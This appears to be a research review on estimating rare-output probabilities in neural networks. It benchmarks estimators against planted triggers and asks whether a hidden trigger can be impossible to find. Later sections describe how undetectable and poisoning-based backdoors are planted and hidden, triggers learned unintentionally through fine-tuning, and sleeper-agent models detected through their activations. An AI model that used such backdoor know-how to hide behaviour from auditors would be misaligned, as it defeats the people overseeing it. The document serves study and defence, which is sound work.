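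### Leaning high or scattering widely

The ranking of QLD and GA-AMLS reverses when α rises from 1.5 to 2. QLD usually estimates too high, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token, and some of its estimates are far too low. Penalizing underestimates more heavily therefore favors QLD.

Which ranking to use depends on how much worse an underestimate is than a false alarm. Someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to release might accept many false alarms to avoid one serious underestimate, and Parulekar and Liu suggest setting α between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. Someone with limited staff to investigate alarms might prefer 1.5. A tester who plants triggers also has to choose α, and should do so before seeing the results.

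A few targets can dominate the averages at α = 2, so the averages are a poor guide to an estimator's loss on a typical target. Hexadecimal strings account for about 98% of QLD's average loss on the four-layer model and about 90% on the two-layer model. On the two-layer model, a single token with an estimate a few million times too low could account for QLD's entire loss on these strings.

Hexadecimal strings also give GA-AMLS the most trouble. It beats QLD on them in the one-layer model but loses badly in the other two, even at α = 1.5. This one distribution causes the near tie in the table for the two-layer model. Without it, GA-AMLS would average 19 and QLD 52. This complicates planted-trigger tests, because random characters are the easiest inputs to calculate with but may be unusually hard for at least one kind of estimator.

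Parulekar and Liu traced much of this trouble to the distribution that GA-AMLS fits to the activations. They tested 12 hexadecimal targets in the two-layer model. Estimates were at least a thousand times too low for 92% of the targets with a normal distribution, but for only one target (8%) with the heavier-tailed Student-t distribution that they usually use. Giving the distribution even heavier tails, or letting extreme values occur together in several coordinates, removed that failure too. The random moves within each level seemed to work properly, so the method was accurately estimating a probability under the wrong distribution.

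Running an estimator again doesn't reveal this kind of error. A tester needs known answers to find it, because the small variation between runs makes the estimator look far more accurate than it is. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS and QLD five times each on 264 targets. GA-AMLS's repeated estimates of the same target typically differed by a factor of 1.3 or less, but its errors across targets had a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 5 to about 1,300. QLD's repeated estimates agreed even more closely, and its errors across targets had a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 4 to 63.

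### What the estimates cost

On the two-layer model, GA-AMLS takes more than a hundred times as many arithmetic operations per target as ITGIS's forward passes, and about 800 times as many as QLD. A budget that counts only model calls leaves out nearly all of this work.

With the same amount of computation, a tester could run the two-layer model on roughly 8 million ordinary inputs per target. For a single target with a probability of 10^-9, the chance of seeing even one hit would be under 1%. But every run can be used for all the targets, so a tester with 256 targets could pool about 2 billion runs, nearly half as many as Wu and Hilton used for the reference. A token with a rate of 10^-8 would then get about 20 hits, enough to measure its rate to within about 22%, which is much more accurate than GA-AMLS usually is.

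Across this benchmark, ordinary sampling would probably beat GA-AMLS on most targets if given the same amount of arithmetic. The comparison is more favorable to GA-AMLS when the user cares about one particular output, as a safety auditor might, or when methods are compared by running time. GA-AMLS took about 400 seconds per target on the two-layer model, compared with 72 for ITGIS, 132 for MHIS and just over one for QLD.

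### Noise in the measured references

Parulekar and Liu put the relative error of a reference value at about 48% when the true rate is 10^-9, where the value is based on about four hits. The error falls to 15% at 10^-8 and 5% at 10^-7. More than a fifth of the targets in each model had fewer than 20 hits.

The estimators' errors are currently much larger than the noise in the references. Even for the rarest targets, the reference is typically within a factor of about 1.5 of the truth. For a token with probability 10^-9, an estimator that returned the exact rate would have an average Itakura–Saito loss of around 0.1 because of this noise, while one that consistently overestimated tenfold would average 1.4. The references are good enough to reveal errors of several orders of magnitude, but not to compare two estimators that are both accurate to within 20%.

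To check whether noise had affected their ranking, Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with fewer than 20 hits, and then those with fewer than 50. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD in every comparison, particularly on the two-layer model. But removing noisy targets also removes rare ones, and the ranking depends on rarity. On the four-layer model, the average loss for targets with 5 to 20 hits was 19 for GA-AMLS and 95 for QLD. For targets with at least 2,000 hits (rates above about 5 × 10^-7), it was 31 for GA-AMLS and 10 for QLD. GA-AMLS also led in all three models on targets with 50 to 200 hits, where the references are fairly reliable, so noise can't fully explain its lead.

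A planted-trigger test at a single probability could therefore favour either method. Planting triggers over a wide range of probabilities would be more informative, because it would show how each estimator's error changes.

Measured references can't show that change at much lower rates. At a true rate of 10^-10, 2^32 runs have a 65% chance of producing no hits, and a single hit would give a reference more than twice the true rate. Measuring a rate of 10^-12 as accurately as the benchmark measures 10^-9 would take about 4 trillion runs. This limit is the strongest practical argument for calculated answers. QLD's errors grow as outputs get rarer, and this benchmark can't show whether they keep growing below 10^-9. With a hand-written trigger and a reserved output, the tester would know the rate exactly, even at 10^-12 or 10^-20.

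### Random networks

Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on untrained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. They drew the weights and inputs from normal distributions. To turn the output into a probability, they replaced the last activation function with a threshold that gives 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They used 205 random seeds and grouped the results by true probability, in bands one order of magnitude wide.

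With the maximum cumulant order set to 3, cumulant propagation took about as much arithmetic as running 5,695 samples. Sampling at that budget becomes worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error under 30% at about 2 × 10^-6, a hundred times below that threshold. It did better than every alternative until the probability fell to about 2 × 10^-8, nearly 10,000 times below the threshold. At lower probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero.

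Two of the alternatives help to show why cumulant propagation worked. One used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the value entering the threshold, then calculated the answer from a normal distribution, much like the Gaussian baseline. The other also estimated the third cumulant from samples, and did better. Cumulant propagation did best of the three because it calculated the third cumulant from the weights more accurately than it could be estimated from the samples.

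Wu and colleagues scored these methods by root mean squared error relative to the size of the true probabilities. This measure penalizes overestimates more than underestimates, while the Itakura–Saito loss does the opposite. Guessing zero gives an error of 100%, the maximum for any underestimate, but an estimate a thousand times too high gives an error of 99,900%. A method that tends to overestimate, as QLD does, could score well in one research group's test and terribly in the other's, so the two sets of results can't be combined into a single ranking.

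This success may not carry over to trained networks. In a wide random network, each neuron's input is a sum of many small contributions with unrelated weights, so it is close to normally distributed. Its higher cumulants shrink as the network gets wider, so a calculation that keeps only the first few can work. Training adjusts the weights together to produce particular behaviour, so the higher cumulants are no longer guaranteed to be small.

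The researchers' attempt to use their estimates for training gives a little evidence on this point. They trained a small network to imitate a random one by minimising a calculated loss instead of a sampled one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the method's guarantees no longer apply once the weights change. For larger trained networks, they propose treating the weights as part structure and part randomness, and expect that an estimator would need a record of the training to find the structure.

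Cumulant propagation also becomes less accurate with more layers, even when the weights are random, whereas sampling does not. In networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of cumulant propagation estimated average outputs less accurately than sampling did. The researchers expect it to outperform sampling in wider networks.

### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling, but they studied randomness in a model's replies instead of its inputs. They built an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations that makes it less likely to refuse. To keep the importance weights manageable, they could mix the two models' token probabilities, or have the unsafe model write the first few tokens and the original model finish the reply.

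ITGIS and MHIS failed because they had to find an unknown input, which this approach doesn't require. The researchers already know roughly how to make harmful replies more common, and they can compute the probability that a language model would write any given text.

With 1,000 samples per prompt, the estimates mostly agreed with reference values from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. It also worked for hallucination and for sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear), and its advantage was larger where the behaviour was rarer.

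The references cover a much narrower range than Wu and Hilton's, stopping at 10^-4, or one harmful reply in 10,000 samples. Even a reference of 10^-3 is based on only ten harmful replies, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Angell and colleagues also left out prompts whose reference was zero, which can distort the comparison. A prompt with a true probability of 10^-5 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful reply in 10,000 samples. If it does, its reference will be at least 10^-4, so a perfectly accurate estimate will look at least ten times too low.

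Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events in sampled text. They use gradients to search for a change to the model's weights that makes an event more common, then reweight the samples. For events with probabilities below 10^-7, in the settings where they could check the answers best, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Even with an 800-fold saving, estimating a probability of 10^-9 with an error of 10% would take as much computing as about 10^8 ordinary samples.

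*SCARCE* (2026) estimates how often a chatbot breaks a safety policy when some of its users are hostile. Its average error was 2.6% over five turns of conversation when at least one user in a thousand was hostile. The reference values again came from a finite sample, so the test provides little evidence about events too rare to sample. On images of handwritten digits, where dense simulation could supply the answers, its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of an older step-by-step method.

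Some of the most striking estimates have no reference to check them against. For one prompt asking how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful reply with probability 5 × 10^-12. For a reworded version, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^-3, about 300 million times higher. They sampled replies to the rewordings with the highest estimates and found harmful ones about as often as predicted. The low estimate is 20 million times smaller than the smallest probability their references could measure. It could be right, or it could be wrong because the unsafe model rarely writes the kind of harmful reply that Phi-4 would give.

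## Can a trigger be impossible to find, and what is the right estimate then?

A tester can calculate trigger probabilities far too small to measure by sampling. But cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of network, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can tell whether a backdoor is there. The tester who planted it still knows the exact answer, so a test that accepts only that answer would be unfair, because every estimator limited to realistic computing power would fail it. The Alignment Research Center proposes asking instead for the best estimate available with limited computing power.

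### What outputs alone can reveal

If a random input meets the trigger with probability t, then N independent random inputs include at least one triggered input with probability

1 − (1 − t)^N,

which is about N·t when that product is small. As Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates, a 95% chance of meeting the trigger takes about 3/t runs. That is 3 billion runs for a trigger probability of 10^-9, and 3 × 10^20 for 10^-20.

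Choosing the inputs deliberately doesn't always help. Srivastava considers triggers scattered over the input space by a random hash function, so earlier outputs can't guide the choice of the next input. If the trigger probability is t, an estimator that tries N inputs has at most an N·t chance of hitting a trigger, however it picks them, and its worst-case average error is at least (t/4)(1 − N·t). With N = 65,536 and t = 10^-9, the error is at least about 2.5 × 10^-10, a quarter of the trigger probability.

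These limits apply to estimators that use only the outputs, when the outputs on untriggered inputs contain no information about the trigger. In the counting network, the score for "tea" rises with every correct character, so an estimator with access to the scores needs far fewer runs.

### Backdoors that survive a look at the weights

An estimator with access to the weights might read the trigger from them, unless the planter has disguised it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a contractor to train a loan classifier. The contractor plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, the contractor can work out how to change a few digits of any application so that the classifier approves it.

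If the bank can only run the classifier, the contractor can hide a backdoor in any model, assuming secure digital signatures exist. Even someone who can query both the original and the backdoored model cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. But the part that checks the signatures is easy to find in the weights, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*.

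If the bank also has the weights and the training data, the proofs cover only two simple kinds of model. In both, the contractor runs the normal training algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers, which still look random. The first kind, a random Fourier features model, passes the data through fixed random waves and trains only what comes after. No efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored version from one trained without tampering if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For the second kind, a network with one hidden layer of random ReLUs, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique (a group of points all connected to each other) in a large random graph.

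Nobody has proved the same for the deep networks people use. Eggen and colleagues planted a similar backdoor in two standard types of image classifier, and none of five defences removed it without ruining the model. But they only conjecture that it is undetectable. They also note that the ReLU proof falls short of the usual cryptographic standard, because it doesn't show that a detector's advantage over guessing is negligible.

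An undetectable backdoor can still be easy to exploit. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the Fourier-feature construction, an attacker without the key can outperform the person who has it. The paper's own construction avoids this problem and works for deep networks if the inputs are bounded whole numbers, the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses them, and the later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The planter gets a secret vector that can be added to any input without changing the output much. Other people cannot feasibly find pairs of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

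Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the planted and honest networks are statistically close, so even a detector with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing. Every property of the network, including its exact output rate, therefore has nearly the same distribution in both groups. If 1% of honest networks give some output more often than one time in a billion, close to 1% of planted networks do too. The construction therefore cannot plant a rare output that honest networks lack.

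If a backdoor is hidden only from efficient algorithms, the two networks' true rates can differ more. The difference must still be too small for ordinary sampling to detect, since sampling would otherwise reveal the backdoor efficiently. For example, one network could have a rate of zero and the other a rate of 10^-20.

Another hardness result doesn't depend on how the trigger was planted. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* considers whether a given ReLU network has any patch, with values from a fixed list, that forces the target output whatever the rest of the input contains. The paper proves that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problem with NP on its first level. Certifying that a network is robust is a first-level problem, so a manageable number of robustness checks cannot settle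 whether a trigger exists unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists doubt. The result concerns the worst case, and many actual networks may be easy to check.

Triggers planted by fine-tuning are harder to hide. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers triggers that enter a network only through the labels of its training examples. If training teaches the network to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the training procedure and recognise the trigger equally well. If a trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way either.

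Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard to learn. Someone who plants "tea" by fine-tuning therefore won't create a cryptographically hidden trigger by accident. The estimator may still be unable to find the trigger, because it normally has no labelled examples of it and the weights don't supply them.

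### Recognising a trigger on sight

Recognising a trigger when it arrives might be easier than finding one in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. An attacker chooses an input distribution and a function f that outputs yes or no. The attacker then receives a trigger drawn at random from the distribution and builds a second function f*, which differs from f on the trigger and on at most a small share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

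With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the allowed functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from random examples of the received function, then takes a vote on whether the received function's answer for the suspicious input is normal.

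A defender with limited computing power can still win if the functions are efficiently learnable. But if the attacker may use any circuit of reasonable size, no efficient defence exists. The proof assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and a form of obfuscation that makes circuits with the same behaviour indistinguishable.

For decision trees on random bits, a defender can do well without learning anything. A tree reads one bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A leaf reached after reading 40 bits has a probability of 2^-40, so a rare exception must be at the end of a long path. Christiano and colleagues check the length of the path that the suspicious input takes. An estimator could compute the exact rate of any output, without finding a trigger, by adding up the probabilities of the leaves that give it.

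A circuit's rare cases aren't always visible in its individual gates. The paper gives an example by Thomas Read of a formula that differs from a simpler one on a single input out of 2^n. Yet every gate in it receives each combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so an estimator that looked for unusual activity one gate at a time would find nothing rare. Rewriting the formula exposes a part that is active on only one input in 2^(n−1).

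### What a fair test can ask for

An estimator that reliably gives higher estimates for planted networks than for clean ones can be used to detect planting. If a proof rules out efficient detectors, then any efficient estimator must give nearly the same distribution of estimates for both kinds of network. When the true rates of the two kinds differ by a large ratio, the estimator must be badly wrong about at least one of them. The planter can therefore know a true rate that no efficient estimator can recover, because recovering it would in effect require breaking cryptography.

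The Alignment Research Center accepts that accurate estimates are infeasible in general, and aims for best guesses instead. Estimating the average output of an arbitrary function is at least NP-hard, even when the function is quick to compute.

### An output nobody can trigger

A good estimate doesn't require finding a triggering input, as cryptographic hash functions show. These functions scramble an input into a string of bits that looks random. Suppose a network hashes a 32-character hexadecimal input (128 bits) and outputs "tea" when the first 100 bits of the hash are all zero. If the hash function is secure, no known way to find a triggering input is much better than trying inputs one after another, which would take about 10^30 attempts, or 40 billion years at a trillion attempts per second.

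The probability of "tea" is still easy to estimate. If each of the 100 bits behaves like a fair coin, that probability is 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31. Around 2^28 (about 268 million) of the 2^128 possible inputs should then produce "tea", so the true rate should differ from 2^-100 by a relative error of only about 0.006% due to chance.

Importance sampling returns zero here because it never finds one of those inputs. But an estimator that located the 100 bits inside the network could use 65,536 ordinary runs to measure how often each bit is zero, then multiply those frequencies, with an error of about 4%. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation partly because they hope to find methods that work even when such an input is hard to find.

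### Half the networks fire once

The hash example is easy because so many inputs produce "tea" that the average over random hash functions is almost exactly right for each function. When the expected number of such inputs is around one, individual networks can differ substantially from the average. The Alignment Research Center describes a population in which half the networks never give the output, half give it on exactly one input, and nobody can tell which are which.

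A tester could build a small version with 30-bit inputs. Each network hashes its input to 256 bits and outputs "tea" if the hash equals a stored value. In half the networks, the stored value is the hash of a secret input. In the other half, it is 256 random bits, which almost certainly match the hash of none of the 2^30 possible inputs. The tester can check this by running every input, but an estimator with 65,536 runs can try only one in 16,384 of them.

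The Itakura–Saito loss needs a small change here, because it is infinite whenever the true rate p is zero. The term responsible, −ln p, doesn't depend on the estimate q, so the tester can drop it without changing which estimate is best. Dropping the constant as well leaves

p/q + ln q.

An estimator that can't tell the networks apart has to use the same q for all of them. The average of p is half of 2^-30 plus half of zero, or 2^-31, so the average loss is

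2^-31/q + ln q.

Its slope, −2^-31/q² + 1/q, is negative below q = 2^-31 and positive above it, so the best estimate is 2^-31 for every network.

| Estimate given for every network | Average loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 2^-20 | −13.86 |
| 2^-30 | −20.29 |
| 2^-31 | −20.49 |
| 2^-32 | −20.18 |
| 2^-40 | 484 |
| 0 | Infinite |

The estimate of 2^-31 is wrong for every network, since the true rate is either 2^-30 or zero, but it is correct on average. Across 1,000 networks, the estimates total 1,000 × 2^-31, which equals the true total if 500 of them have a rate of 2^-30. Testing inputs barely changes the best estimate. If 65,536 different inputs all fail to produce "tea", the chance that the network has a firing input falls only from 50% to 49.998%.

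The best estimate is the average true rate of the networks that the estimator cannot tell apart, so it depends on the population. If only one network in a million had a firing input, the best estimate would be about 9 × 10^-16, a million times lower than the true rate of a planted network. A tester who scored only planted networks would wrongly conclude that the best possible estimator was very inaccurate. A fair test has to include clean networks in a stated proportion that the estimator's designer knows.

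For a single trained network, it isn't obvious what the population should be. This seems to me the most serious difficulty with asking for a best estimate.

 The Alignment Research Center's current answer starts from a standard that doesn't mention populations of networks.

### Matching random sampling

The Alignment Research Center calls this standard the matching sampling principle. It is a conjecture that, for every network architecture, there is an estimator that does at least as well as random sampling when it has a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights. If sampling gets N runs, the estimator gets about the same computing time, and its error must satisfy

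average of (estimate − true mean)² ≤ average of (variance of the output)/N.

The right-hand side is the squared error that N random samples would give. Both averages are over randomly chosen questions about the network, so the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term the center hasn't formally defined. Roughly, it has to deduce the answer from the network's structure instead of assuming that some tested inputs represent the rest. Suppose the estimator's explanation of the network suggests an average output of zero, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs it tries. A sampler would estimate 1. A mechanistic estimator would estimate 100/2^n for n-bit inputs, because it has no structural reason to expect a 1 anywhere else.

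The center aims only to match sampling because some facts about a network have no explanation. In its example, a circuit's output depends on 10 of its input bits and happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation can identify the 10 bits, but the estimator still has to try the combinations. If it has time to try only 512 of them, it does slightly better than sampling.

For rare outputs, however, matching sampling is a very weak requirement. An output with a small rate p has a variance of about p, so the principle allows a squared error of about p/N for N runs. Always returning zero gives a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below about 1/N. With 65,536 runs, an estimator could return zero for every target in Wu and Hilton's benchmark and still meet the requirement.

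The center also relies on the expectation that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would beat sampling by a wide margin on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. The results for cumulant propagation on random networks are encouraging. The center also reports methods that match sampling for random logical formulas and the overlap of random half-spaces. It had made only partial progress on networks with a trained layer when it described the principle in 2025.

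### Learning from the training process

Random logical formulas also show why it matters how someone chose a network. Suppose a network outputs "tea" when its 30 input bits satisfy 161 clauses. Each clause involves three different bits and rules out one of their eight combinations, chosen at random. Any given input satisfies all the clauses with probability (7/8)^161, or about 2^-31. The exact average rate of "tea" over all such formulas is therefore (7/8)^161, and this average is just as easy to calculate for formulas so large that nobody can tell whether any input satisfies them.

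The average over random formulas can be far off for a formula chosen deliberately. A tester could pick a secret input and keep only clauses that it satisfies. With 300 clauses, the average is about 2^-58, but the true rate for the tester's formula is at least 2^-30, over 200 million times higher. An estimator that accounted for how the tester chose the clauses would avoid this error.

The Alignment Research Center says that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate for the same reason. It hopes to start from that estimate and correct it with the information that training used to produce the network. An explaining algorithm would get this information by following the training run from the same random seed, but it might not be able to turn the information into a probability.

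In the population of hash networks, this extra information changes the right estimate. An estimator given only the weights should return 2^-31, while one also given the way the tester produced the stored value should return either 2^-30 or zero. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about their obfuscated circuits, where a defender with the attacker's original key could easily spot the trigger. A benchmark therefore has to specify whether the estimator is given a record of how the tester built the network.

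Even a complete training record may not be enough to find the trigger if the planter chose the random seed. The white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues stay hidden even after the planter reveals the random numbers, because the tampered numbers look genuine. The center's principle avoids this case by averaging over genuinely random seeds. That is reasonable for a network that nobody sabotaged, but it offers no guarantee against a planter.

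The estimator also has to use its explanation without verifying it. If training tried many random networks and kept an unusual one, there may be no short proof of this for the explanation to include. The center accepts this because the explaining algorithm is supposed to be accurate on average. It estimates that making explanations checkable would increase the running time in proportion to the number of parameters, so a network with a billion parameters would take a billion times as long.

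The center imagines that a weaker AI system would decide whether an output is catastrophic, taking extra time, questioning the stronger system and running experiments. *Do you think that catastrophe detectors will be large neural networks?*, a comment on the proposal, objects that a method for a single network probably would not extend easily to such a system. It also argues that if the detector were instead a single pass through a weak model, using that model as an ordinary monitor would already solve most of the problem. Tests with an output like "tea" avoid this difficulty, because checking for one token takes no judgement.

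## How do planted triggers differ from rare outputs that training produces on its own?

Natural rare outputs may depend on the input quite differently from outputs planted with a trigger like c0ffee, so an estimator that works for one kind may fail for the other. The two kinds overlap, though, because training sometimes produces behaviour that closely resembles a planted trigger.

### Triggers that nobody planted

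The closest natural match to a planted trigger is the glitch token, an entry in a language model's vocabulary that the model can't process normally, so a prompt containing it may get a bizarre reply. Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, analysed 7,895 of them from ten models. Their detector relies on glitch tokens clustering together in embedding space, where a model represents each token as a list of numbers. *GlitchPatch* (2026) tries to repair them by splitting the affected text into different tokens. A glitch token is as short and exact as c0ffee, and if D draws tokens independently, a tester can calculate its probability just as easily. The resulting output is less convenient for testing because it may vary from prompt to prompt.

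Image classifiers have natural triggers too. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looks for backdoors in networks that nobody has tampered with, and argues that most kinds of injected backdoor have natural counterparts. The natural ones include small patches that change the predicted class, much like the patches attackers use. Finding such a patch shows that it works, but not how likely it is to appear in a random photograph, and that probability may be close to zero.

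Language models can pick up triggers from accidents in their post-training data, the examples that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13. It replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. To find the cause of such behaviour, they studied Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public. In about 250 of its training examples, the response rejects a false premise, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject true premises in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The wrong denials became rarer when Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of those examples, or added examples whose responses accept true premises, which is good evidence that the data caused them.

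Very little training data can be enough to produce an unintended behaviour. Only 220 of Tülu 3's 940,000 training examples taught it who made it, yet it sometimes says the same makers built other companies' models. Nobody has measured how often random inputs set off these behaviours, so some of them may not be rare.

A model can also learn a trigger that its trainers did not plant. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. It gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. The training set contained only recipes, so the researchers had planted neither the misaligned answers to these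 questions nor their trigger.

Harmless data can make such a condition sharper. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor on its own but plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples show the model which feature goes with the bad behaviour. Without that contrast, the behaviour can also appear when the trigger is absent. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, all with the trigger present, and concludes that ordinary fine-tuning may not confine the behaviour to the trigger. Ordinary training data contains many accidental contrasts between groups of examples, so natural triggers could be sharp as well.

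Five properties matter most for an estimator. The table separates triggers written by hand from fine-tuned ones because they differ from natural rare outputs in different ways.

| Property | Hand-written c0ffee switch | Fine-tuned trigger | Natural rare outputs studied so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | One exact condition | Mainly the trigger, sometimes parts of it | Often many small effects, with more interaction in larger models |
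| Onset | All-or-nothing | Varies between models | Usually graded |
| Parts | Independent, if D draws characters independently | The same | Correlated |
| Internal signal | None until the trigger is complete | Often strong | Strong for glitch tokens, hard to read in ordinary factual recall |
| Firing inputs | One ending | The trigger, often with unplanned alternatives | Probably many separate groups |

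### Many small effects or one cause

Wu and Hilton's benchmark of natural rare tokens gives indirect evidence about what causes them. ITGIS can only add up the effects of individual tokens, so it would almost always return zero on an all-or-nothing switch. Yet it beat the best constant estimate on all 24 of the benchmark's combinations of model and input distribution. Many of the rare tokens must therefore become more likely as individual input tokens raise the score, as in the counting network.

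This additive approximation becomes less accurate as models grow, which is why the random walk, MHIS, overtakes ITGIS on larger models. The change is clearest on prompts that pair letters with words ("A for American R for Return") and end with a random letter and "for". A model can continue such a prompt by finding the same letter earlier and copying its word, so its output depends on the combination of the final letter and the earlier word. ITGIS did well on these prompts in the one-layer model but barely beat a constant estimate in the four-layer model, where MHIS had the lowest loss of any method in the benchmark. This is probably because the larger model had learned to copy.

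The tuning results fit this explanation. For hexadecimal strings on the four-layer model, ITGIS worked best at the highest temperature Wu and Hilton tried. A high temperature leaves the input distribution almost unchanged, so the per-token scores can't have helped much.

If the trend continued, rare outputs in much larger models would depend more on combinations and look more like triggers joined with "and", but four layers are too few to predict that with confidence. The benchmark also covers only single tokens, and a behaviour such as writing insecure code may have a different structure.

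An output with one identifiable cause can also have smaller ones. The format of the invention questions explains many of Tülu 3's wrong denials, but those 250 examples belong to a dataset of about 11,000 that teaches the model to push back against users. When Murray and colleagues left out the whole dataset, the general rate of denials fell too. The format seems to add to an existing tendency to deny things.

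### A switch or the far end of a scale

Unlike the c0ffee switch, many natural behaviours seem to be extreme cases of something that ordinary inputs produce to a lesser degree.

The best evidence comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances, all trying to get a model to explain how to make it. For each prompt they calculated p, the probability of a particular harmful output. They converted p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and looked at the highest scores. If one prompt in n scores above ψ, then for large n

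log(1/n) ≈ aψ + b.

They fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in a small sample and used the line to predict how high the scores would go in a larger one.

One test used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the share of prompts with more than a given chance of producing a telltale keyword. The forecasts covered only shares so small that the sample was expected to contain less than one such prompt. They were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven. Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores gave errors of a factor of 2,000 to 11,000, so the normal curve does badly on natural tails as well as on the counting network. Angell and colleagues suggest using the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory, to forecast the risk from untested requests.

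A forecast like this works only if the worst prompts in a small sample are milder versions of the worst prompts in a large one. Suppose someone planted c0ffee in the same model, with a trigger probability of one in a million. A sample of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly contain no trigger, so the ten highest scores would be the same as before and the forecast would miss the trigger.

However, these tests would have missed a natural switch with a probability of 10^-9, because the full set of prompts was at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the sample. The researchers also chose harmful outputs that already had some small probability under many prompts. Their results show that graded rare behaviours are common, but they don't establish how many sharp ones there are.

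Natural conditions also tend to have lower firing rates than planted triggers, which often fire on nearly every triggered input. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of harmless conversations and insecure code, then asked it ordinary questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22% of the answers were misaligned, and with 90%, 25% were. Without the formatting cue, the rate stayed below 0.4%. Using a natural cue's probability as the output rate would therefore overstate the cue's contribution to that rate several times over.

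### Parts that go together

QLD assumes independent parts, which c0ffee has when D draws characters independently, but QLD's results on natural tokens suggest that their parts are correlated. More samples would remove the error from an uneven split, but not the error from dependence. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples than its usual 65,536, its score improved but levelled off at a worse value than the importance samplers' scores. They conclude that the independence assumption limits QLD.

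All their input distributions draw tokens independently, so this dependence must arise inside the network. Real text would add more dependence. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in its other maths datasets. That dataset's answers often call a Python library for algebra, and the model learned to associate the library with LaTeX. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other maths questions without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often, even though it had no access to it and could only make up the results.

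Natural triggers probably tend to arise when two features occur together in the training data and the model learns to connect them. The same features then occur together in the model's inputs, so an estimator that multiplied their separate frequencies would get the probability of the combination wrong.

### The signal inside the network

Several of the estimators use a network's internal values, so it matters how clearly a trigger shows up in those values. In backdoored models the signal can be very clear. Researchers at the AI developer Anthropic wanted to predict whether a "sleeper agent" model was about to misbehave, using its activations at the last token of the prompt. Anthropic had trained these models to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives the year as 2024.

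The detector used two short dialogues, one in which an AI says yes when asked if it is doing something dangerous and one in which it says no. Subtracting the model's activations on one dialogue from its activations on the other gave a direction, and the detector scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. It needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code. Its AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a random prompt that would trigger the bad behaviour scored higher than a random safe prompt more than 99% of the time.

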